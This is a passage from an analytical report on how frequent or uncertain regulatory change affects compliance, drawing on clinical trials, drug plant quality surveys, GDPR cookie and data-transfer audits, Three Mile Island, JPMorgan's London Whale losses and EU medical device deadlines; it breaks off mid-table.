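Phase III trials have about 13% more amendments than phase I trials but nearly 14 times as many deviations. The number of amendments can't explain most of the difference in deviations. Phase III trials involve more patients, hospitals and visits, so there are many more chances to depart from the protocol.

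In the 2022 study, trials with more sites, countries and endpoints (the outcomes that researchers measure) were more likely to have an above-average burden of deviations. Longer trials also tended to have somewhat more deviations, with a correlation of 0.32 for total duration. The team also calculated the correlation between deviations and substantial amendments, but reported only the correlations with trial length as significant.

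Disease categories with more amendments don't always have more deviations. Cancer trials have more of both than other trials. Phase II trials in rare diseases have nearly 65% more amendments than those in other diseases, but rare disease trials have fewer deviations, and these affect a smaller share of their patients. However, patients with rare diseases and the specialists who treat them may differ from others in ways that affect deviations more than amendments do.

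Cilley, Kaliaev and Malikova (2025) provide the most direct test in *Impact of Protocol Amendments, Personnel Experience and Social Determinants of Health*. They examined 14 trials at one Boston hospital, with 202 patients and 671 recorded deviations. All the trials tested products that combined a drug, a device or a biological material with another component. Trials with more amendments did not have significantly more deviations, either in total or per patient, and neither did trials with more amendments that changed the consent form.

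The evidence is too thin to support Cilley and colleagues' conclusion that the hospital managed changes well by training staff promptly. With only 14 trials, the correlation they used would need to reach about 0.4, on a scale from -1 to 1, to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. One surgical trial also accounted for 251 of the 671 deviations. Only nine deviations were major, far too few to show whether amendments affect the mistakes that endanger patients.

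Deviations can also lead to amendments. In *Multicenter Phase 2 Trial of Sirolimus for Tuberous Sclerosis*, staff reported 64 deviations and violations, many of which prompted amendments that permitted reasonable departures and so reduced future deviations. If a hospital keeps missing an impractical three-day deadline for a scan, extending the deadline to seven days may help more than extra training. In such a trial, amendments and deviations would be correlated even if each amendment made the protocol easier to follow. Some of the later drop in deviations would also occur only because the amendments changed what counted as a deviation.

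Outside events can obscure the effect of amendments on compliance. *Data quality in an HIV vaccine efficacy clinical trial in South Africa* describes 4,074 deviations that staff reported among 5,407 enrolments. Omitted data or procedures made up 69% of the deviations, and staff attributed 54% of those omissions, or about 37% of all deviations, to the national COVID-19 lockdown. Sites typically learned of a deviation a month after it happened, so a researcher who counted deviations by the date of discovery could blame an amendment for mistakes that came before it.

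None of these studies links amendments to deviations well enough to show whether one causes the other. Rising deviation totals are weak evidence of a causal link. Clinical Leader's *Endpoints, Procedures, And Deviations Are On The Rise* (2026) reports that average deviations per pivotal trial have more than doubled, but the average number of procedures in a phase III protocol also rose from 187 to 301 over a decade. Getz says in the same article that companies have not historically recorded deviations well.

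The 215-day delay could allow a much better test. Because the same amendment reaches hospitals at different times, researchers could compare deviations at hospitals that have just adopted it with deviations at hospitals still using the old version, much as the German loan records allowed a comparison of the same banks under two rules. They could then separately count deviations from procedures that the amendment left unchanged. A temporary rise in these would suggest that learning the new version had taken attention away from familiar work. Repeating the comparison for second and third amendments would show whether changes close together do extra harm.

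### Quality systems and staff behaviour

Surveys of drug plants are meant to measure staff behaviour more directly than inspection grades or deviation counts do. In 2014 the Parenteral Drug Association, a drug manufacturing industry body, surveyed plants about quality culture, meaning staff habits and attitudes towards product quality. The survey, reported in *Quality Culture Survey Report* (Patel, Baker and colleagues, 2015), compared employees' behaviour at each site with the maturity of the site's quality system (how well developed its formal arrangements for preventing and correcting defects were).

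Sites with more mature systems also tended to report better behaviour. Friedli, Buess and colleagues (2018), in *The Impact of Quality Culture on Operational Performance*, reported that this correlation was significant and confirmed it with a database of drug plants kept by the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland. They also found that plants better at supplying high-quality drugs on time scored higher on both system maturity and behaviour than low-performing plants.

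The pattern is some evidence against the idea that formal procedures are mostly for show. If most quality systems had little connection to daily work, better systems should not go with better behaviour. But a statistically significant correlation can still be weak, and plants have reason to describe themselves favourably. A manager who is proud of a site may rate both its procedures and its people highly, which would produce a correlation even if the two were unrelated. Both research teams also included employees of large drug companies. A profitable company may be able to afford both good systems and enough staff to follow them, in which case installing the system alone would not improve behaviour.

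Friedli and colleagues propose using the maturity of a quality system as an indicator of quality culture, because outsiders can assess a system more objectively than behaviour. That may work in a confidential survey, but it becomes riskier once an inspector rewards a mature system, because a company can buy the procedures, forms and software without changing how anyone works. American judges made a similar inference when they treated the existence of a complaints procedure as evidence of fair treatment.

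Neither survey examined rule changes, so they can't show whether mature systems help plants cope with frequent revision. It seems plausible that they would, since a plant with accurate procedures and training records can more easily find everything a new rule affects. Researchers could test this by checking whether plants with mature systems recover faster after a revision and whether their inspection results decline less between visits.

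## Data protection: interviews inside companies and audits of their products

Outsiders can check how companies treat personal data more easily than they can check a drug plant's survey answers. Researchers can interview a company's privacy staff, or visit its website, refuse tracking and record what the site does next. Most of this research concerns vague rules or the GDPR, a single large reform. Transfers of personal data from Europe to the United States are the exception, because the EU's highest court has twice struck down the legal arrangement that companies relied on.

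### Privacy officers and engineers

Bamberger and Mulligan (2011), in *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, examined how American corporations managed privacy in practice, which nobody had studied at length since 1994. They interviewed chief privacy officers (the executives responsible for how a company handles personal information) whom peers had named as leaders. These officers had little detailed guidance from American law. Federal statutes cover only particular areas, such as health, financial and children's data. Elsewhere, companies mostly have to infer what the law requires from the cases the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brings, so the standard can develop without a change to the statute.

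Although critics called this law weak and confusing, the officers said they were moving beyond notices and consent forms and trying to prevent uses of data that would violate customers' expectations. For example, a sentence in a shop app's privacy notice might make it lawful to sell records of where customers go, but an officer who thinks about expectations would ask whether customers would be appalled to find out, and might stop the sale. Bamberger and Mulligan attribute the change to the FTC, privacy advocates, market and media pressure, and the growth of a privacy profession.

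For *Designing Without Privacy*, Waldman (2018) interviewed the engineers, programmers and lawyers who turn such policies into products, and observed some product development. Many thought privacy meant notifying users how the company used their data. Many also equated it with encryption, which protects data from thieves but doesn't limit what the company itself collects. Few engineers remembered meeting one-on-one with a lawyer or privacy professional to discuss their work, though some had attended short group sessions on security.

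For the 2020 article on legal endogeneity, Waldman also interviewed privacy professionals and executives of companies that sell compliance products, and watched demonstrations of the products. Waldman describes training, audits, checklists and paper trails that companies used mainly to reduce the risk of lawsuits and investigations. Where the law was clear, it often required a process, and software could generate records of that process even if the company didn't change how it used data.

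Much of the disagreement comes from whom the researchers interviewed. By Waldman's count, Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed nine leading officers. Interviews with admired officers can show what a good privacy programme looks like, but not how common such programmes are. The engineers Waldman interviewed had less influence than the officers over policy but more over what the software collected. The vendors sold tools for documenting compliance, so they were bound to talk a lot about documents. Waldman's interviewees were not a random sample of the industry either, and the 2018 article calls its results preliminary and partial.

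The research also covers different periods. Bamberger and Mulligan published their article five years before the EU adopted the GDPR. By 2020 the GDPR was in force, California had passed its own privacy law, and a market had developed for products that help companies comply with both.

The researchers also defined success differently. Bamberger and Mulligan studied how officers understood their task and what had shaped that understanding, while Waldman asked whether privacy affected product design. If an officer persuades the board to adopt strict principles but the engineers never hear of them, Bamberger and Mulligan could count the company as a success and Waldman could count it as a failure. So both accounts could be accurate, even for the same company.

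Bamberger and Mulligan warn reformers not to remove the legal flexibility that allowed these practices to develop, whereas Waldman argues that vague law lets compliance staff interpret it to suit their employer. But both find that regulators matter. The officers' ambitions grew as the FTC became more active, and Waldman found that companies that had faced strong regulatory action were better at building privacy into design. Vague rules may work reasonably well when companies expect a regulator to object to a self-serving interpretation.

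None of these interviews measured how often the rules changed. Bamberger and Mulligan's work suggests that a standard can evolve without destroying commitment in companies with capable and influential officers, but it provides little evidence about other companies.

### When assessments change a product

The GDPR's advance assessments of high-risk data uses can change a product if they come early enough and the assessor has some authority, though a company can easily treat them as more forms to file. For example, a delivery company might plan an app that tracks its couriers' phones all day. Before the engineers build it, an assessor could ask why the company needs to know where couriers are after work, and the engineers could limit tracking to working hours with little extra work. If the assessor arrives a week before launch, it is easiest to describe the tracking accurately and approve it.

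Waldman acknowledges that many privacy professionals work hard to protect consumers. The better results at companies that had faced regulatory action suggest that formal privacy work is not always for show. But these companies may differ from others in size and resources, and their staff may have learned to talk about privacy more fluently. Interviews alone can't show whether their products collect less data.

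### How the rules reach developers

Websites get much of their legal interpretation from ready-made software. Cookies are small files that a website stores in a visitor's browser, some to keep the person logged in and others to let advertisers follow them from site to site. Cookie banners ask visitors to accept or reject the optional ones. Many developers install a banner from a consent management platform, a company that supplies banners and records visitors' choices. Nouwens, Kristensen and colleagues (2025), in *A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners*, found that these companies supplied 67% of the banners they studied, and that three organizations held 37% of the market.

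A developer who installs a cookie banner may rely on the supplier's understanding of the law. *Navigating Cookie Consent Violations Across the Globe* (2025) found that visitors' ability to reject a particular cookie depends on whether the supplier has a template for the local law. It concludes that suppliers and developers probably configure banners according to their own, often incorrect, interpretations of regional privacy law. That conclusion is based on websites' behaviour and suppliers' documentation, which are less direct evidence of how developers think than Waldman's interviews.

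Even a conscientious developer can struggle to learn what the rules require. Nouwens and colleagues note that the French regulator treats closing a consent banner as a refusal, but the Swedish regulator does not. Danish guidance rules out a green button as an unfair nudge, but few other regulators have commented on colours. A company with customers in all three countries faces complex and uncertain requirements even if none of the guidance changes.

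Suppliers of cookie banners could make it much cheaper for websites to comply with rule changes by updating one template for thousands of customers. In *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happened by replaying archived copies of 11,364 websites from 30 European countries at 25 points between 2018 and 2024 and recording whether the banners offered a way to reject cookies. The major suppliers' banners never all became compliant, even after large fines made the requirement obvious. In 2024, 55% of banners from Cookiebot and 49% from OneTrust had a reject option, compared with 13% from Cookies Consent and 27% of banners with no known supplier.

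Compliance rose similarly on sites with and without a supplier, so Dimova and colleagues conclude that website owners drove most of the improvement. Nouwens and colleagues put more weight on the suppliers, which explained 18% of the variation in compliance. These findings may be compatible, because an owner who wants a lawful banner may choose a supplier that makes one easy to set up. The choice of supplier would then predict compliance even if the owner's intentions were the main cause.

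### What websites do before and after a refusal

EU law has required consent for non-essential cookies since a 2009 amendment to the ePrivacy Directive, a separate law on the confidentiality of communications. According to Nouwens and colleagues, the GDPR changed little about what websites had to do, because the EU's Court of Justice later interpreted the older definition of consent just as strictly. They think websites rushed to install banners in 2018 mainly because they feared the GDPR's fines. Cookie consent is therefore an unusual case in which a large reform changed the penalties more than the duties.

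Audits of websites can test whether a cookie banner offers a real choice, whether tracking starts before the visitor chooses, and whether it continues after a refusal. Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance*, studied about 97,000 websites popular in the EU. Of the sites that let visitors reject cookies, 65.4% probably collected visitors' data even after a refusal. *Navigating Cookie Consent Violations Across the Globe* reports its own audit and summarizes two earlier ones, by Sanchez-Rola and colleagues in 2019 and Bollinger and colleagues in 2022.

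| Audit | Websites | What counted as a failure | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanchez-Rola and colleagues | 2,000 | Tracking before consent | 92% |
| Bollinger and colleagues | About 30,000 | At least one of eight kinds of violation | 94.7% |
| Bouhoula and colleagues | About 97,000 | Probable data collection after a refusal, where the site offered one | 65.4% |
| Nouwens and colleagues | 254,148 | A consent banner that did not meet minimum requirements | 85% of banners |
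| *Navigating Cookie Consent Violations Across the Globe* | 1,793 | At least one cookie that did not match the banner or the visitor's choice | 96.2% for EU visitors |
| Dimova and colleagues | 2,479 | No choice between accepting and rejecting in September 2024 | 69% |

These percentages do not form a trend, because the audits covered different websites and counted different failures. The 96.2% figure is especially easy to misread because it includes any site that sets even one cookie its banner doesn't list, whether a developer forgot to list a language preference or the company deliberately ignores refusals. The 65.4% figure is more worrying because it concerns visitors who had explicitly said no.

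Part of the explanation is technical. According to *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), when a visitor opts out, websites often still contact advertising companies, attach a marker showing the opt-out, and leave those companies to discard the data. A website can therefore add a banner without removing any of its advertising code. In another audit, which *Navigating Cookie Consent Violations Across the Globe* summarizes, 74% of websites did not pass the refusal on to the outside companies.

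The law does seem to affect products to some extent. *Navigating Cookie Consent Violations Across the Globe* audited the same websites from eight regions and found that they set almost 12 more cookies on average for visitors in the United States than for those in the EU. Companies can evidently reduce tracking where they expect the law to require it, and many don't do so for other visitors. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on privacy regulation, also found some evidence that after the GDPR took effect, websites set fewer cookies before visitors consented. It reports that setting cookies before consent was even more common on EU government websites, so advertising income can't be the only reason for it.

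*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (2026) reports the newest measurements, from November 2026. Websites with a banner set an average of 12.7 cookies before the visitor made any choice. The average was 50.6 after the visitor accepted and 12.8 after the visitor refused. Refusing therefore avoided about 38 additional cookies but did not reduce the initial number. Many of the early cookies may be necessary or harmless, but about 17%, or roughly two per site, were for marketing, which requires consent under EU law.

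Researchers could check app stores' privacy labels in a similar way. Developers declare on these labels what data their app collects, so a researcher can run the app, record what data it sends and compare that with the label.

### Guidance, fines and the reject button

Dimova and colleagues followed the same websites for six years, so they could compare changes in banners with the dates of regulators' actions. Of the 2,479 websites that had a banner throughout, the share that let visitors choose between accepting and rejecting rose from 2.9% in September 2018 to 30.7% in September 2024. The biggest increases came in 2022 and 2024, years after the GDPR took effect.

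France gives the clearest sequence of events.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2020 | The French data protection regulator, CNIL, publishes a recommendation on cookies |
| March 2021 | The grace period for following its guidelines ends |
| December 2021 | CNIL penalizes Google and Meta for making refusal harder than acceptance |
| April 2022 | Google announces that it will redesign its banner |

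Dimova and colleagues report that 16% more French websites were compliant in March 2022, after the penalties, and another 22% by September. They saw no comparable increase after the recommendation or the end of the grace period. Only 81 French websites in the sample had a banner throughout, so these increases involve at most a few dozen sites. Still, the timing suggests that many owners did not change their banners until they saw a company penalized for ignoring the rule.

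Complaints had a similar effect. In May 2021 the Austrian campaign group noyb contacted 500 websites that used OneTrust's banners and threatened to report them to regulators. By August, 42% had fixed the problems. The share of OneTrust banners with a reject option in Dimova and colleagues' sample rose from 33% in March 2021 to 47% in December 2022, although the French penalties probably also contributed.

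The evidence on guidance is less clear. In September 2024, an average of 38% of banners had a reject option in the 12 countries for which Dimova and colleagues list dated national guidance, compared with 24% in the 10 countries for which they list none. But five of the 12 countries published their guidance only in 2022 or 2023, and a country where people care about privacy may have both an active regulator and careful website owners. Slovakia had no listed guidance or enforcement cases, yet 43% of its banners had a reject option.

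Nouwens and colleagues studied far more websites and found little evidence that guidance or fines affected compliance. One possible reason is that they compared countries, which makes effects that cross borders hard to detect. When France penalized Google, for example, the company changed its banner across the EU. Nouwens and colleagues also applied a stricter standard than Dimova and colleagues, who accepted a reject option even if visitors had to open a settings page to find it. However, one member of Dimova's team works for CNIL, which has an interest in showing that its fines work.

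A new reject button is also weak evidence of substantive compliance. Regulators can see the button more easily than any other part of the system, so website owners have the strongest reason to fix it. Bouhoula and colleagues found that many such buttons did not stop data collection. To find out whether fines reduced tracking, researchers would need to press the button on the same websites every year and record whether tracking continued.

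### Data transfers to the United States

EU law allows companies to send personal data to another country only if the data remain adequately protected there. The European Commission can decide that a country, or an arrangement with it, provides enough protection. It has approved three arrangements with the United States, one after another. American companies can join them by publicly committing to privacy principles.

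| Arrangement | In force | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbor | 2000 to October 2015 | Struck down by the Court of Justice |
| Privacy Shield | July 2016 to July 2020 | Struck down by the Court of Justice |
| Data Privacy Framework | Since July 2023 | In force, with an appeal pending |

Companies therefore had no such arrangement for nine months in 2015 and 2016, and for three years from 2020. The underlying duty to protect the data stayed much the same, but the arrangements that satisfied it changed. The court objected mainly to American intelligence agencies' access to the data, which no private company could change.

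The usual alternative is a set of standard contractual clauses, in which the company receiving the data promises to protect it. A European retailer that uses an American payroll service could sign these clauses in the week after a court ruling and keep sending payroll data to the same servers. Employees' information would be no safer than before unless the two companies also checked what data they needed to send, or encrypted it so that the recipient couldn't read it.

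Facebook continued to send Europeans' data to the United States under standard contractual clauses after the 2020 ruling. In May 2023 the Irish regulator decided that the clauses and Meta's additional safeguards did not solve the problem the ruling had identified, fined Meta €1.2 billion and ordered it to suspend the transfers within about five months. The Data Privacy Framework came into force less than two months after that decision, so Meta never had to separate the European data from its American systems. Waiting cost Meta a large fine, but a company that had rebuilt its network in 2021 might have found that the law no longer required the change.

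In February 2025 Microsoft announced that it had completed its EU Data Boundary, a change to its systems that lets European business and public-sector customers keep data from its main cloud services within the region, with some exceptions. The change remains useful whichever transfer arrangement is in force, unlike a contract that refers to a framework the court has struck down. But it does not remove the risk entirely, because American law can require American companies to hand over data they hold abroad. Few smaller companies could afford a similar project, though they can buy services from those that have completed one.

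Microsoft also wants the current framework to survive. ServerNews' *Microsoft поможет Еврокомиссии отстоять механизм передачи данных из ЕС в США* (2026) reports that the EU court has allowed the company to help the Commission defend the framework against a challenge by Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament. Wery's *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis* (2025) reports that the EU's General Court rejected that challenge in September 2025. Latombe then appealed to the Court of Justice.

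Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, counts more than 3,700 participants in November 2026. That is the number of organizations that have made the legal commitments, not the number that have changed where they store data, how much they send or who can read it. Meta and Microsoft are too unusual to represent the other participants.

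A 2026 US Supreme Court ruling added to the uncertainty by upholding the president's dismissal of an FTC commissioner without cause. The FTC enforces companies' promises under the framework, and noyb argues in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* that the agency may no longer be independent, which has major implications for transfers. Max Schrems, noyb's honorary chair, brought the cases that ended both earlier arrangements and was drafting another challenge in August. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, asked the Commission in July to review the framework. American and Commission officials told a conference in November that they saw no threat to the framework's core functions, but they are responsible for running it.

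The transfer case combines repeated change with severe uncertainty, so it can't show how much harm either would do alone. Signing new clauses and waiting can be the cheaper choice even for a company that takes privacy seriously, as in the earlier example of a firm awaiting a court ruling. Companies can avoid much of this problem by making changes that would help under any likely ruling, such as sending less data.

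### The proposed GDPR amendments in late 2026

On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and several other digital laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes its main changes to data protection. Information would not count as personal data for a company that couldn't reasonably identify the person it relates to. Companies would have to notify regulators only of data breaches likely to pose a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. Websites would have to let visitors refuse consent with one click and obey a choice that visitors set once in their browser. The Commission estimated that the whole package would save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029.

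The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position on October 21, 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White (2026) reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council kept the existing definition of personal data and proposed standards for pseudonymization, which replaces names and other identifiers with codes. It also wants national entry points for reporting security incidents, instead of the single European one the Commission proposed.

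The Council rejected the browser setting as well. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the Council would keep the current cookie rules but add more exceptions to the consent requirement, such as for measuring a website's audience. A site could not ask again for four months after a visitor had accepted or refused. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. Germany had wanted the Commission to assess the effects of the change beforehand.

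Dimova and colleagues favour the browser setting because it would give every website the same technical signal to obey. It would also simplify audits, since a researcher could send the same refusal to thousands of sites without searching each banner for the right button. But websites might still ignore the signal or pass it on to advertisers that ignore it, as many do with refusals now.

None of these amendments was binding in early December 2026. The European Parliament expects to agree on its position in February 2027 and can negotiate a final text with the Council only after that. GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that rates politicians on privacy, counts more than 1,000 amendments by members of the Parliament. Like the American bank capital plans of 2023 and 2024, the proposal has so far created uncertainty but no binding change. A company that has built support for the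 browser setting might never need it, but current rules already require its reject button to work.

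## Accident inquiries and case reports

The German loan records showed that banks underreported risk, but not who in the banks knew about it. An official inquiry can often find out who knew, because investigators can demand emails, listen to recorded calls and ask people what they understood at the time. According to Carrier Management's (2013) account of a US Senate inquiry into a trading loss at JPMorgan, a model designer wrote an email about holding less capital, and an employee in the bank's risk group then told the designer by phone, "What I would do is not put these things in email."

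An accident inquiry can show how a rule contributed to one failure, but not how often such rules cause failures. Governments order inquiries after disasters, so most of the cases examined are failures. If 50 firms rush a new procedure into use and one has an accident, investigators study that firm and may blame the rush, although the other 49 did the same without harm. Investigators also know the outcome, which makes early warnings look clearer than they did at the time.

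### The Three Mile Island inquiry

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the reactor core melted, but little radiation reached the public. President Carter appointed John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, to lead an inquiry.

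The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that the equipment was good enough to have kept the event minor, and that the fundamental problems were with people and organizations. It criticized the plant's managers and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. It noted "a preoccupation with regulations" and argued that rules as voluminous and complex as the NRC's could harm safety.

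Part of its reasoning was that utilities, their suppliers and the NRC had to work immensely hard just to confirm that plants complied, and that people then came to equate meeting the rules with being safe. After years without visible harm to the public, the belief that plants were safe enough had become a conviction, and few people asked what the rules had missed.

The rules were not written for the kind of accident that happened at Three Mile Island. Regulators and designers had concentrated on the worst equipment failures they could imagine, such as a break in a huge cooling pipe. Machines must respond to such a break because people are too slow, so the operators' understanding seemed less important. In the accident, smaller failures confused the operators. The Kemeny Commission thought combinations of small failures were much more likely than huge breaks and deserved equally thorough study.

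The inquiry criticized the volume, complexity and focus of the rules, not how often they changed. The point about effort is a reason to be wary of adding requirements, but the neglect of small failures was a reason to revise the rules sooner. The inquiry had no comparison group of plants with simpler rules and acknowledged that it had not examined the whole industry, so its view that complex rules can reduce safety is an informed judgement rather than a measured effect.

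The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, recommended strict government standards and also asked the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. It wanted each company to have a separate safety group reporting to senior management. It also wanted the industry to collect operating experience from every plant and make any necessary changes by "realistic deadlines".

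### The requirements that followed the accident

The NRC responded with a long Action Plan, and some of its requirements interfered with others. In July 1980 the agency sent utilities a letter that included limits on operators' overtime. It was also requiring plants to have more licensed staff and marking licence examinations more strictly. An NRC tracking document records that these measures together affected the supply of licensed operators for plants about to open. Each measure made sense alone, but the stricter examinations made it harder to find the extra staff that the other two required.

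The NRC also struggled to keep up with its own plan. In reply to criticism from the GAO, it said it had extended the deadlines and would now review many changes after plants made them instead of before. Plants no longer had to wait for approval of those changes, but they might have to redo any that the agency later rejected.

In 1981 senior NRC managers surveyed utilities about how regulatory changes affected safety. The NRC reported that the "pace and nature of regulatory actions" had created a potential safety problem, which is unusually direct evidence about the speed of change. According to NUMARC (1991), an industry body that quoted the survey in a letter to the NRC, utilities complained that changing requirements were "a moving target" that wasted money and staff time. These are the opinions of companies that had to pay for the changes, but the NRC's own managers thought the problem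 deserved further study.

The new work also took inspectors away from routine checks. Nichols and Wildavsky, in *Nuclear Power Regulation* (1987), report that NRC representatives admitted to Congress that the agency had completed only about 30% of its required inspections. They suggest that this may have contributed to a 1982 leak at the Indian Point plant in New York. That link is speculative, but the diversion of inspectors fits the earlier argument about limited attention, which here applies to the regulator as well as the firms.

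Added safety equipment could also create new hazards. Nichols and Wildavsky describe snubbers, devices that stop pipes from shaking in an earthquake. An NRC inspector told them that "four snubbers" had become 4,000 or 5,000. Snubbers can fail, they block access for inspections, and they make the piping more rigid, which puts more stress on it whenever the reactor heats up or cools down. In older plants with cramped buildings, maintenance jobs also took longer, so workers risked higher radiation doses. The added complexity would have caused these problems even if the NRC had phased in the same devices slowly.

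Not every frequent change caused such trouble. Professional associations wrote the detailed codes for materials and construction and sometimes revised them every six months. Each plant's technical specifications stated which version of a code applied there, so a new edition did not automatically require every plant to start again. Nichols and Wildavsky mention this arrangement only in passing and do not test how well it worked. Still, it shows that rules can change often without every organization having to absorb every change.

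*Improvement in the NRC regulatory programs*, a summary by NRC staff, reports that the agency changed its organization and practices after the 1981 survey. In *NRC Senior Management Survey of the Impact of NRC Activities*, Taylor told the commissioners that by 1989 industry was again warning that the agency's activities might not be having the intended effects on safety. In a second survey by the agency, utilities again complained about the number of requirements. They also admitted complying with requests that mattered little for safety because they feared poor ratings from the NRC. Many of these requests came through letters and inspectors' comments, so a count of formal rule changes would have missed them.

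Yet plants had become safer. NUMARC called the improvement over the decade "uncontroverted", even in a letter criticizing the NRC. The two sides disagreed about whether regulation or the industry's own efforts had caused it, and NUMARC thought it was probably a mixture. The complaints about pace may have been justified, but they were about the burden of a programme that coincided with better safety.

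Some critics thought the NRC was too slow. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group POGO, counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that at least 62 plants had not yet made. The NRC had declared some of these issues "resolved" as early as 1978. If POGO is right, the agency had a decoupling problem of its own, since it closed issues on paper that remained open in the plants. A large backlog would also build up if the NRC issued requirements faster than anyone could carry them out, so the two criticisms may describe the same problem.

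### A quick change that improved a reactor

One of the new requirements soon led to an engineering improvement. During the accident, overheated metal around the fuel had reacted with water to produce hydrogen, which burned and caused a pressure spike in the containment, the sealed building around the reactor. The NRC then required new plants to be able to survive a burn at least that large. The rule affected Sequoyah, a Tennessee plant that the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, was preparing to open.

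Nichols and Wildavsky report that TVA's engineers recalculated the building's strength. They found that it could withstand three times the pressure previously required, but would survive a burn like the one at Three Mile Island by only a small margin. TVA therefore decided to install glow plugs, which ignite hydrogen before enough builds up to cause a dangerous burn.

TVA had considered filling the building with nitrogen, in which hydrogen can't burn. Another utility had objected to this years earlier because workers would have to enter a hot, cramped space wearing breathing apparatus, which would endanger them and discourage inspections. Because the NRC's requirement for Sequoyah specified a result rather than a device, TVA could choose a method that avoided these problems.

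This was substantive compliance, and the evidence comes from two authors who were mostly criticizing the NRC. No accident has tested the igniters at Sequoyah, though, so while the case shows that a fast rule change improved a design, it doesn't show that the change saved lives. The change also had advantages that many revisions lack, since it addressed a hazard that had just appeared in a real reactor and engineers could calculate whether their building met the requirement.

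### JPMorgan's new risk model

In 2012, traders in JPMorgan's London office lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Their positions were so large that other traders nicknamed one of the group the "London Whale". The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) draws on nearly 90,000 documents, more than 200 recorded calls and message exchanges, and over 25 interviews. Several former London employees refused to take part, so for their accounts the investigators relied partly on extracts that the bank read out from its own interview notes.

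JPMorgan's trading losses began when its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, tried to prepare for revised Basel rules. The rules were about to increase the capital required for the office's derivatives. Jamie Dimon, the bank's chief executive, testified that the office's risk-weighted assets would have tripled under Basel III, according to *JP Morgan loss was bungled attempt to cut Basel III RWAs*. In December 2011, Dimon and the finance chief told the office to reduce those assets.

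The direct way to cut risk-weighted assets was to sell positions. The traders estimated that selling about a third of the portfolio would cut risk-weighted assets by $10 billion but cost $516 million. Their manager, Javier Martin-Artajo, proposed a $13 billion cut, with $7 billion coming from changes to the models that measured risk. At the 8% minimum capital requirement, that $7 billion would reduce required capital by $560 million without any sales.

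The model that later became notorious calculated value at risk, in this case a daily loss that the bank expected to exceed on about five days in 100. Changes in value-at-risk modelling accounted for only $0.5 billion of the $13 billion in Martin-Artajo's plan, or about $40 million of capital. The model's designer, Patrick Hagan, had first worked on two related models, which he told the investigators were supposed to produce lower risk-weighted assets. He then adapted one of them to make the new daily measure, which the bank used for its internal limits and public reports.

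JPMorgan gave a different account, saying that it had planned the new model for more than a year to comply with the coming Basel rules and that the old one exaggerated risk. Some evidence supports this. Hagan described the method as conservative and predicted higher results, and the traders seem to have believed that the old figures were too high. People can want both a more accurate model and a lower number, especially if they expect the more accurate model to produce a lower number.

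The more immediate cause of the rush in January 2012 was that the office and the bank as a whole had both exceeded their limits on value at risk. Dimon approved a temporary increase in the bank's limit after he was told by email that the new model would cut the office's value at risk by 44%. The bank's reviewers found problems with the model but approved it on January 30 before anyone had fixed them. The office's value at risk immediately fell from $132 million to $66 million. The bank considered lowering the office's limit from $95 million to $70 million to match, but did not.

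The capital rules therefore help explain why the office was rewriting its models, but the breached limit better explains why the bank rushed this one into use. The Subcommittee is justified in calling lower risk-weighted assets a key motivation, but it would be wrong to conclude that the bank adopted this model mainly to reduce the capital it had to hold.

The new figure was also partly a mistake. Hagan had to copy data into spreadsheets by hand, and the bank later found a calculation error that probably halved one of the model's main inputs, the volatility of prices. Meanwhile the traders kept buying, and the portfolio's net size grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion three months later. The office never breached its limit under the new model. The bank's main regulator had received copies of emails about the change but asked no questions at the time.

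One of the new Basel measures, the comprehensive risk measure, did give a warning. It estimates how much a portfolio could lose in a very bad year. For this portfolio, it rose from about $2 billion in early January to $6.3 billion by late February, close to the eventual loss. The office's chief market risk officer wrote that the numbers looked "like garbage", and later explained that this meant they were unreliable. The near match is partly luck, because the measure estimates an extreme loss, not a likely one, but the tripling in seven weeks deserved an investigation.

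The bank was preparing for one large, complex reform, so this case can't show whether frequent reforms would have done more harm. It does suggest that when new rules give a firm a legitimate reason to replace its models, reviewers find it harder to tell whether a lower estimate reflects better measurement or just suits the firm. That risk would recur with each revision of the rules.

### Postponed deadlines for medical devices

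The deadlines in the EU's Medical Device Regulation have changed more than its main requirements. The EU adopted the regulation in 2017, after a French company sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone. Manufacturers of all but the lowest-risk devices must get a certificate from a notified body, an independent organization that checks the product and the company's quality system. Many devices already had certificates under the older, looser rules, so the EU allowed a transition period, which it then extended.

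| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| April 2017 | The new rules will apply from May 2020, and old certificates will expire by May 2024 |
| April 2020 | The EU postpones the start to May 2021 because of the pandemic |
| March 2023 | Old certificates can remain valid until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk, if the manufacturer applies for a new one by May 2024 |

If manufacturers waited, applications should have surged just before May 2024. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), funded by the European Commission, regularly surveys notified bodies on the total number of applications they have received. The increase from one survey to the next shows how many arrived in between.

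| Period | Increase in applications |
|---|---|
| June to October 2023 | 2,411 |
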